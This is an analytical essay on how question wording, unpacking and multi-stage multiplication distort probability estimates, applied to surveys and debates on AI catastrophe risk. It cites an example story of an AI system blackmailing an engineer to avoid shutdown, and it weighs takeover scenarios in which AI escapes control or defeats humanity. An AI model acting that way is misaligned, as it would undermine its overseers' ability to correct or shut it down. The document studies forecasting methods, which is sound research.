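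A vivid story can raise a probability estimate even when no one assigns probabilities to its steps. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with as many deaths. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the first event and 3.1% for the second.

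In another problem, students ranked possibilities about a man under police investigation. One version said that he had killed an employee, and the other that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. Of the students who saw the version with a motive, 50% ranked it above the possibility that the man was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw the version without one. Tversky and Kahneman report that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind unprompted. In a story where an AI system blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down, the motive could meet all three conditions for many readers.

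### Predictions and conditions

The table gives the predicted effect of each mechanism on the estimated probability of catastrophe.

| Mechanism | Effect on the estimate | Conditions | Direct test on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps bring escapes to mind | Lower | Readers consider how each step could fail | No; tests of whole chains point the other way |
| Separate estimates for routes | Higher | Each route gets a number, and someone adds them | Not applicable |
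| Answers lean toward one half | Product lower for likely steps, higher for unlikely ones | Forecasters judge each step separately and multiply | No; seen in single yes-or-no judgments |
| Omitted routes | Lower | The chain or the forecaster misses ways to reach catastrophe | No; seen in fault trees |
| Far-fetched examples | Lower for routes, higher for escapes | One number covers the whole list | No |
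| One judgment of several steps | Higher | People do not multiply | Yes, with spinners and marbles |
| Vivid story | Higher | The story supplies a plausible cause that readers would have missed | Yes, with floods and diplomatic crises |

Several of these mechanisms can make a direct estimate higher than a product, but the gap does not show which estimate is wrong. Suppose every answer a forecaster gives is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.7 on the correct probability and 0.3 on one half. For a chain of six steps, each with a correct probability of 0.9, the correct probability of the whole chain is 53%. The forecaster's direct estimate is 52%, but the product of the six step estimates is 23%, so the product is wrong. If the correct probabilities are instead those that Carlsmith gave his premises, the whole chain has a probability of 5.1%. The forecaster's product is then 3.9%, which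 is fairly close, but the direct estimate is 19%.

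## How wording and splitting change answers in surveys about AI

Several surveys about AI have asked about similar outcomes in different words and received very different answers. We can attribute a difference to the wording only if respondents were randomly assigned to each version, since otherwise the groups may have held different beliefs from the start. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used random assignment for many of its questions. In the fall of 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues.

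### All tasks or all occupations

One group of researchers predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group predicted the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116. Both questions were about whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

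Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The predicted date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was much later in each of the three published surveys in the series. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
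|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random. The gap in 2023 is therefore due to the questions, not to differences between the people who answered them. But the questions differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations".

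Before predicting a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for an occupation they named as likely to be among the last that machines could take over. These questions unpack "all occupations" into an "and" list and draw attention to its hardest item. Someone who has just predicted that machines will not replace judges until 2100 can't coherently answer 2050 for all occupations. People who answered the question about tasks had no such reminder and may have overlooked the hardest tasks.

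If the list caused the gap, it made full automation seem further away by bringing obstacles to mind. In the experiments with spinners and marbles, people made the opposite error and overestimated the chance that several things would all happen.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they mention several other possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a disruption had reason to give a later date for occupations. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. The explanation about physical work is somewhat weakened by the occupations respondents named, since the two largest categories were computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, and science, with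 77. A survey that randomly omitted the questions about particular occupations could show how much those questions matter.

In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also derived a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the remaining distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the direct forecast of 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. The occupations forecast therefore looks like the outlier, although progress in one research area is not the same as progress on every task.

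Respondents to the 2023 survey also rated how much society should prioritize AI safety research after reading either four examples of such research or the same four plus a fifth, about reducing bias. The extra example made no detectable difference among 1,329 people. They rated priority rather than probability, but the result resembles the finding that naming a typical pet hardly changed students' estimates.

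### Asking for a year or for a probability

The researchers also answered questions about dates in one of two formats, randomly assigned for the whole survey. Half gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would be 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do all tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second.

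Answers may differ between the two formats because respondents take a list that extends to 50 years as a sign that progress will take decades. The difference is not an unpacking effect, since the event has the same description in both formats. A pull toward one half doesn't explain it either, because someone whose evidence supports 50% for a certain year would still answer 50%.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) pointed out that no statistical analysis supported the difference between formats in the 2016 survey. The same difference appeared in 2022 and 2023, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The widely quoted date of 2047 therefore combines two very different sets of answers.

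*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another team's 2019 survey of AI researchers, which also used both formats but changed the definition. Machines had to outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, instead of outperforming people on all tasks. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts warns that much of that survey's data is not directly comparable with its own, especially since wording can have such large effects.

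### Extinction in different words

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the answers from 2023.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
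| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Loss of control over AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its mean and median estimates were higher. The means differ by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The means differed in the same direction in 2022, though only about 150 people answered each question.

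This resembles the Istanbul experiment, in which forecasters rated a diplomatic break as more probable when the question included a cause for it. The AI researchers' mean rose by only about a fifth, whereas the Istanbul average more than tripled. The researchers' median doubled, but many people round their answers to 5% or 10%, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

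All respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-term effects of machines that can do every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the means in the table, even though the category should include extinction and the question assumed that such machines would exist.

The number of options might explain the difference in means. The equal share is 20% with five options and 50% when people judge only whether extinction will happen. In the equal-share formula, a weight of 0.24 on the equal share and evidence that supports 5.5% would give 9% with five options and 16.2% with two, which match the means. But the formula also predicts that the typical answer rises by about seven points, whereas the median was 5% for both questions. The higher mean must therefore come from the people with higher estimates.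 The questions also differed in wording, and the one about extinction came later, at the end of the survey, so random assignment can't isolate the effect of the five options.

Comparisons between surveys of different people are much weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the extinction question by choosing a range. Their median answer before the event was 40–60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The adapted question included an added phrase about "unimpeded" development, but the audience had also chosen to attend the event, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered, so none of the difference can safely be attributed to the wording.

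### The superforecasters' two answers

The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument gave its six premises median probabilities of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% the forecasters gave to all six premises being true.

This gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent, because they may doubt different premises. Suppose three people judge a chain of two premises. One gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, another gives 0.1 and 0.9, and a third gives 0.1 to both. The median for each premise is 0.1, so the product of the medians is 0.01. But the three people's own products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and the median of those is 0.09, which is nine times as high.

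The panel's direct estimate of 6% applies only if general AI arrives by 2070. The panel gave that a 40% chance, so the overall risk is at least 2.4%, about twelve times the product of the premises' probabilities and more than twice the overall figure for the premises. But forecasters weren't randomly assigned to the wordings, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from splitting and how much from the direct question's later deadline and different definitions.

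The panel's answers about 2070 also depended on how the AI was described. The panel gave an 80% chance that AI with the abilities in Carlsmith's first premise would be feasible by then, but a 40% chance for general AI, perhaps because they thought general AI was a more demanding standard. If they had used 40% for the first premise too, the product of their estimates for the premises would have fallen to 0.1%.

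These differences matter less than the panel's disagreement with Carlsmith about the later premises. The panel thought the first three premises were more likely than he did. If it had accepted his probabilities for the last three, the product of all six would have been about 10%.

### Total risk and risk by cause

Other surveys have asked about both the total risk of extinction and the risk from separate causes, which is an "or" split. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months in 2022, but neither group changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6% for the specialists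 and 1% for the superforecasters.

The table compares the superforecasters' medians for each cause with their medians for the total. The figures for catastrophe, which includes disasters short of extinction, come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Biological (for extinction, engineered pathogens) | 1.8% | 0.01% |
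| Causes not due to humans | 0.05% | Not included |
| Sum of the figures above | 7.98% | 0.46% |
| Median for the total | 9.05% | 1% |

The sums are smaller than the totals, the reverse of what most experiments found when people judged parts separately. The totals also cover causes missing from the table, so the result is not necessarily superadditivity. The same people judged the causes and the total, so they could make their answers consistent, as the historians did when they answered two questions in succession. The tournament didn't randomly assign people to packed or unpacked questions, so its results can't show how splitting affected the estimates.

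The medians for individual causes also may not add up to the median total. If three forecasters each give 3% to a different cause and zero to the others, the median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 3%. This problem was probably smaller in the tournament, because people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If everyone ranked in the same order on every cause, the medians would add up exactly. A proper test would compare each forecaster's total with the sum of that forecaster's answers for individual causes.

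The choice of statistic can reverse the order of the risks. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI is about five times their median for nuclear weapons. But *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that at the 5th percentile of the tournament's forecasts, leaving out answers of zero, the annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons is 7.4 times the risk from AI.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

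For very small risks, the format of the answer may affect estimates far more than splitting does. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

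The institute did not randomly assign people to the two formats, but ordinary changes of mind could hardly explain such a large drop. But the follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it doesn't show which one mattered. The lightning example may have led people to think in hundreds of thousands, while being asked for a percentage may have led them to pick a whole number between 0 and 100. To separate the two explanations, a survey could ask some people for percentages after the same examples and others for "1 in X" without examples.

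AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers say 5% when they mean a much smaller probability. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 10%, and researchers who had thought more about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

These are good reasons to doubt that rounding explains the researchers' median. They give less reason to doubt that a respondent might have only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely and take a number from the scale the survey provides. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected smaller effects on the tournament's participants than on the public. Many of the experts already had views about the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand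 times smaller than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

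## The dispute over multi-stage estimates of AI catastrophe

People who study AI risk have argued for more than a decade about whether multiplying the probabilities of steps gives figures that are too low. An early exchange took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) whether slower growth would improve the chance of "friendly AI" (FAI), meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. He thought that friendly AI needs a series of insights that build on one another, while many people working in parallel could produce unfriendly AI, so faster growth would mainly help the unfriendly kind.

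### Five claims about economic growth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this argument needs five claims to hold:

- Future welfare depends mostly on whether AI is friendly.
- The decisive period will come quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how to keep an AI's goals stable.
- That theory is hard mainly because its insights must come one after another.
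- An extra 1% of economic activity this year noticeably changes how much AI work happens in parallel.

Christiano saw no way to defend a probability above one half for any of the five claims, and he put the probability that all five are true below 1%. Five probabilities of one half multiply to about 3%, so he must have given a typical claim less than 40%.

Yudkowsky called this an "unpacking fallacy" or "conjunction fallacy fallacy". He argued that people who have learned about the conjunction fallacy don't realize how easily they can make any event look improbable by breaking one path to it into a long series of steps. Before the moon landing, someone could have listed many supposedly necessary steps, some of which later proved unnecessary. He also thought that Christiano had given low probabilities to claims that deserved about 90%, and had left out other paths.

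Yudkowsky then gave odds of between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 for the importance of friendly AI, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the two claims about theory, which he merged, and at least 10 to 1 for the effect of growth. He thought the timing didn't matter. Converted to probabilities and multiplied, these odds give roughly 50% to 65%, more than fifty times Christiano's figure. Both men could accept the multiplication rule, but they disagreed about which claims belonged on the list and how likely each one was.

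Christiano replied that most events that happened really were unlikely beforehand, and that the same complaint would apply to a winning lottery number. This is a good defense of a low probability for one particular path, but not for an outcome that many paths lead to. Another commenter in the thread quoted the Project Cyclops report, which discusses the chances of intelligent life elsewhere. If we multiply the probabilities that all of a person's ancestors met, that person's birth looks almost impossible. But if other couples had met, other people would have been born, and life would have gone on much the same.

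A third commenter, Chris Hallquist, spent a few hours reviewing the research on support theory. He found that its experiments mainly split events into alternatives joined by "or", and that splitting usually raised the estimates. In one experiment he described, Van Boven and Epley asked people how severely to punish an oil refinery for its pollution. People wanted a harsher punishment when the description named asthma, lung cancer and throat cancer than when it mentioned only respiratory diseases. Hallquist concluded that this was still not what Yudkowsky had in mind. Nick Beckstead added that we can't tell whether to speak of an unpacking fallacy or a "failure to unpack fallacy" until we know which wording gives better answers.

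Hallquist was right about the experiments, but they are more relevant than his verdict suggests. Christiano's five claims also list five ways the argument could fail, so support theory can predict that reading them makes the conclusion seem less likely. However, the experiments with spinners and marbles found the opposite error, and found it in people's overall impressions, whereas Christiano gave limits for the separate claims. Support theory could therefore explain a low estimate, but it is not evidence that Christiano's was too low.

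### Six stages for Donald Trump

In 2016, Yudkowsky renamed the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". The fallacy is to list stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a small number. His main example came from Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later wiki entry, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, which included Iowa and New Hampshire, the accumulation of delegates and the "endgame". Six stages at 50% multiply to 1.6%.

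By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's estimates of 50% for each of the remaining two would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in August 2015 might not have been crazy. He objects that Silver's figures for the last two stages should have assumed Trump had already passed the first four, and that they were far too low under that assumption.

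Correcting only those two stages would not have changed the forecast much. If Silver had given Trump a 50% chance at each of the first four stages and 74% for the last two together, his August estimate would have been 4.6%. The market price is also an imperfect guide to what Silver should have said in August. By March, traders knew how Trump had won and which rivals had dropped out, while Silver would have had to average over all the ways Trump might pass the first four stages.

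*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, an analysis by the complex systems research institute NECSI, criticizes Silver for treating the stages like six independent coin tosses. Trump's rivals faced obstacles too, and if each of the 17 candidates had to win six coin tosses, their chances of the nomination would add up to only 27%, although somebody has to win it. A forecaster can spot this mistake before the result by estimating every candidate's chances in the same way and checking that they total 100%.

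Silver himself later moved away from treating each stage as a coin toss. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his later figures, which rose from 5% in September to 12% or 13% in early January. Iowa had not yet voted, so Trump had passed at most two stages, and four more at 50% would have given him only about 6%. In May 2016, Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate, as MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) reports. If the last two stages should together have been given 74%, an estimate of 10% to 15% would have required between 61% and 67% for each of the first four, so modest changes to the inputs would have been enough to reach it.

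Silver blamed much of the error on not using a statistical model. Sam Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* and argued that the data had long pointed toward Trump. If they are right, a single direct guess that ignored the same data might have been just as inaccurate.

A single nomination is also weak evidence about the method. A forecaster who gives 2% to each of fifty events should expect one of them to happen. Yudkowsky picked Silver's forecast when Trump was already close to winning. A fair test would also need to include multi-stage forecasts of events that never happened.

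### Conditioning, missing routes and middling answers

Yudkowsky divides the multiple-stage fallacy into three problems. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that an outcome can happen without some of the listed stages. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can push the product of the probabilities toward zero by adding stages.

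It is a logical error to use the wrong conditional probabilities, or to treat the product as the probability of an outcome that could also come about in other ways. How often people make these errors is a question for psychology, as is their tendency to prefer middling answers. A forecaster who conditions correctly, covers every route to the outcome and has good evidence for each number can multiply any number of stages without committing a fallacy.

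The experiments most strongly support the claim about middling answers, since people rated a 95% chance of drawing a solid marble at only about 83%. But leaning toward one half also raises the estimates for unlikely steps, so it does not always lower the product. In the experiment about a car that would not start, people put too few cases under "all other problems", which supports the claim about missing routes. The unpacking experiments don't test whether people revise too little when they imagine earlier steps.

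There is still a good theoretical reason to worry about that. People usually estimate the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe because someone else thinks a catastrophe is likely. If a step that a skeptic doubted comes true, that is evidence for the other person's whole view, including its implications for later steps.

Suppose each of three steps has a probability of 0.3 if a skeptic's view is right and 0.9 if a pessimist's view is right. The skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimist is right, so the skeptic's overall probability for any single step is 0.42. Cubing 0.42 gives about 0.07. But if the first step happens, the chance that the pessimist is right rises to 43%, so the second step should get 0.56. If the second step also happens, the third should get 0.72. The correct product is 0.17, more than twice the first answer.

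People's answers about AI seem to reflect broad views of this kind. Carlsmith's six premises make 15 pairs, and in 13 of them, the probabilities that reviewers of his report gave to the two premises were positively correlated. This is weak evidence because there were few reviewers and the pairs overlap. It also doesn't show that any reviewer conditioned badly, because people who reason perfectly from different views would produce the same pattern.

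A step can also make the next one less likely. If AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments might respond forcefully, which would lower the probability of a permanent takeover. Conditioning each probability properly on the earlier steps can therefore raise or lower the product.

Yudkowsky also described Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. He thought the other routes to revival were too unlikely to matter. He later corrected his first version, in which separate "other" categories had added up to a 75% chance of failure. Yudkowsky had also warned that motivated skeptics are tempted to list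 more stages. Kaufman said that he wanted cryonics to work, and that he had chosen, before building the model, the probability at which he would sign up.

Kaufman accepts that it is very hard to imagine earlier steps going well and account for everything that would follow. He tried to do this when estimating the chance that a simulation of his brain would be too expensive to run. He gave it a low probability because a world that had got that far would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that if cryonics had gone well for decades, the most likely explanation might be that it had become large and successful, which would improve the odds at nearly every later step. Such explanations are harder to include, and revising about thirty probabilities for each one is daunting.

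Kaufman also defends stages as a tool. Businesses estimate how many people will complete a purchase by multiplying the share who move from each step to the next, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can often measure those shares, while nobody can count how often societies fail to control advanced AI. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, wrote in a comment below Yudkowsky's post that its top forecasters used stages all the time. This shows that good forecasters find stages useful, but not that stages make their forecasts more accurate. The few controlled trials have found no clear benefit for yes-or-no events.

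*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which slightly overestimating the probability of each of many alternative routes inflates the total. People rarely add up these probabilities in practice. They tend to call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it can happen in many ways, and leave the overestimate implicit.

### Carlsmith's six premises

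In 2025, in a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky called Carlsmith's 5% estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He complained that it included only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts on its own plans. Another commenter replied that the 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still thought that Carlsmith's report had a multiple-stage problem, because AI could take over even without strong incentives to build that kind of system.

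Raising the 80% estimate to 100% would increase Carlsmith's product only from 5.1% to 6.4%, so most of the disagreement must concern other premises or routes to catastrophe outside the chain. Others in the discussion warned that mistakes look more obvious in hindsight, and that a few anecdotes are a poor basis for judging a whole way of thinking.

A forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report objected that its premises describe how a catastrophe would come about, so readers tend to think about one dangerous AI system or group of systems. To be safe, however, the world must reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance of at least one deployment would be 64%. The reviewer thought that readers would miss this and would also avoid very high probabilities, even when the number of developers justified them.

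Fischhoff's experiment with 12 spinners supports the concern about numbers, since people greatly underestimated the chance that at least one arrow would stop on black. No one has tested whether Carlsmith's wording leads readers to make this mistake. Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought that estimating the chance of a very good future would bring in too many other issues, such as the misuse of AI that works as intended.

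The same reviewer gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. Carlsmith's chain therefore doesn't necessarily lead readers to a low estimate if they are aware of the problem, though it may still do so if they aren't.

### Five chances of escape

A more recent dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with modern methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the probabilities of five ways to avoid that outcome. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the estimates in a long reply. The table shows them beside two sets of slightly different estimates. Each probability assumes that the ways listed above it have failed.

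| Way to avoid catastrophe | Original | A quarter lower | A quarter higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe | 70% | 52.5% | 87.5% |
| Better safety methods work | 70% | 52.5% | 87.5% |
| Alarming behavior leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 15% | 25% |
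| **Remaining risk of catastrophe** | **2.6%** | **9.8%** | **0.26%** |

The risk is the product of the chances that each escape fails, or 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. Lowering the probability of every escape by a quarter almost quadruples the result, and raising it by a quarter cuts the result to a tenth. Few people could say whether their evidence on questions like these supports 70% or 52.5%, so the range around 2.6% should be wide. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the original probabilities are too high or too low.

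Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. As Harms quotes him, he explicitly conditioned each estimate on the failure of the other escapes. He thought Silver's case was different because Trump would very likely have passed the remaining stages once he had passed the first three. In the AI case, he saw real uncertainty at every stage. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the probabilities that an argument depends on.

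Harms replies that intending to condition on earlier failures is not enough. One reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for expecting better safety methods to work is that reinforcement learning, which rewards the AI for good behavior, can steer its motives. Harms calls this double counting, because the estimate for that stage is supposed to assume that ordinary training, including reinforcement learning, has already failed.

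Suppose, for example, that there is a 75% chance that making AI safe is easy, and that ordinary training and better methods each have a 90% chance of working if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Before anyone tries either, each has a 70% chance of working, as in the table. If ordinary training fails, however, the chance that the problem is easy drops to 25%, and the chance that better methods will work drops to 30%. Using 30% instead of 70% for that stage raises the estimated risk of catastrophe from 2.6% to 6%.

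Harms suggests treating ordinary training and better methods as a single stage. The two answers of 70% look cautious, but together they are equivalent to answering 91% for that single stage. Someone who found 91% too confident and answered 80% would arrive at a risk of 5.8%. This part of the criticism doesn't depend on any mistake in conditioning.

Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out, such as deliberate misuse, a gradual loss of human control, and a single dangerous system in a world where most are safe. Bentham's Bulldog estimated misuse separately, at 8%, so the 2.6% covers a narrower outcome rather than overlooking misuse. The single dangerous system is a better objection, because ordinary training could make most AI safe, as the second stage requires, and still leave one system dangerous.

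The charge that answers were pulled toward 50% fits this estimate poorly, although Harms says Bentham's Bulldog commits all three parts of the fallacy. If someone's evidence gave a 90% chance that ordinary training would fail to make AI safe, leaning toward 50% could not bring their answer down to 30%. If Bentham's Bulldog had put a weight of 0.10 on 50% at every stage, his evidence would have supported a risk of about 2.4%, so the lean would have slightly raised his final answer. Critics who think the true risk is much higher must show that his evidence was wrong or that he conditioned badly.

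Harms makes a stronger case when he criticizes taking an "outside view" of each step, which here means choosing a number that seems reasonable without considering what the earlier steps imply. Giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years sounds optimistic, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. In this example, listing the steps to survival makes catastrophe look likely, which is the opposite of the usual effect of listing the steps to catastrophe.

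He uses the same technique himself on the fourth escape. For alarming behavior to save humanity, he writes, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Borrowing a calculation from Bentham's Bulldog, he notes that five steps at 80% each leave only about a one in three chance, well short of 60%. A one in three chance at that stage would put the risk of catastrophe at 4.3%. But this list has the weaknesses that Yudkowsky warned about. A country that has united against AI and won is more likely to support a ban, and the danger might pass without a permanent one.

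Harms would replace the five stages with two questions, whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether it would cause a catastrophe if they did. The original numbers imply a 2.9% risk of catastrophe if people build it, and he considers any estimate of that risk below 5% overconfident or uninformed. One group could estimate this risk without ever having seen the five stages, while another worked through them. The difference between their answers would show how much the stages lower the estimate.

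## Ways of asking that reduce the effect

Harms's proposal to replace five stages with two questions would still leave the answers dependent on wording. A yes-or-no question pulls answers toward 50%, and a direct question leaves people to think for themselves of the ways the outcome could happen or be avoided. Since no wording is neutral, the practical aim is to find questions with smaller errors, or with errors that an analyst can measure and subtract.

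Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, sort biases by how hard they are to correct. They count the conjunction fallacy and subadditivity as easy to correct, because people usually accept that they made a mistake once they see the logic. They count the pull toward equal shares and the effect of removing branches from a fault tree as hard to correct.

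The "easy" label seems too generous for subadditivity, since knowing the correct total did not protect the Stanford doctors.

### Ranks, ratios and levels

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend countering the pull toward equal shares by having people first rank the options, then judge how many times more likely one is than another. Suppose a forecaster thinks cause A of a catastrophe is four times as likely as cause C, and cause B is twice as likely as C. If the forecaster puts the total risk at 14%, A gets 8%, B gets 4% and C gets 2%. The parts automatically add up to the total, so the subadditivity disappears. But if the 14% is twice what it should be, the estimate for each cause will also be twice what it should be.

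They also recommend asking in levels, which here means asking first whether a catastrophe will happen and only then which cause would be responsible. The equal-share formula gives an estimate of how much this could help. Suppose the evidence supports a total risk of 14% and the weight on equal shares is 0.3. If one question lists the three causes beside "no catastrophe", the causes make up three of the four options and their total is 32%. If the first question has only two options, the total is 25%, which is still far too high.

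Montibeller and von Winterfeldt draw their remedies partly from experiments and partly from established practice in decision analysis. They state that ranking options and judging ratios between them reduce the tendency to give each option an equal share. This is plausible, because people have to think about how the options differ to answer a ratio question, but they could still lean toward a ratio of one to one.

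### One event on several lists

An analyst can also ask about the same event using several different lists of categories and compare the answers. The studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found that forgotten causes, ambiguous categories and hints from the questioner did not fully explain why people lean toward giving each category an equal probability. Reminding people of causes, defining every category and explaining that the list is arbitrary will therefore probably leave some of the bias in place, which is a reason to compare answers across lists.

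*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) reanalyzes an experiment that shows why comparing lists is useful. In the experiment, 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court and 308 Berkeley students estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The table gives their average estimates for exactly five heads, which has a true probability of 25%.

| Options in the question | Equal share | Customers | Students |
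|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads, or any other number | 50% | 39% | 34% |
| 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 20% | 28% | 32% |
| Every number from 0 to 10 | 9% | 20% | 28% |

The customers' estimate fell by almost half as the list grew, while the students' fell by only six points. The students were more consistent, but all four of their averages were too high, whereas the customers' answers fell on both sides of the true value. Even the list of eleven options, which should have lowered the students' estimate, didn't bring it down to 25%, so they apparently overestimated the chance of an even split for some other reason.

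A wide spread between lists is a good sign that an estimate depends heavily on the list, but a narrow spread doesn't make the estimate accurate, and neither does averaging across lists. The four averages come to 31% for the customers and 32% for the students.

### Both sides of the question

A simpler check is to ask one person for the probability of an outcome and of its opposite. The answers then tend to total about 100%, as they did for the historians who answered both questions in succession. This prevents one kind of inconsistency, but it can't reveal a pull toward 50%. If the evidence supports 10% and the weight on 50% is 0.3, the person answers 22% for the outcome and 78% against it, which still total 100%. The check is more useful when people know very little. Someone who gives each of two mountains a 43% chance of being the higher one will notice that the answers total only 86%.

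With longer lists, Suleymanov advises telling people that their answers must total 100%, because otherwise they tend to treat each option as a separate yes-or-no question. When the students judged the eleven possible numbers of heads one at a time, their estimates added up to 165%, and the customers' added up to 345%. A fixed total removes this excess, but people may still lean towards giving each option an equal share. When the students' answers for the list with three options had to total 100%, they gave each option about a third, although the true probabilities are 38%, 25% and 38%.

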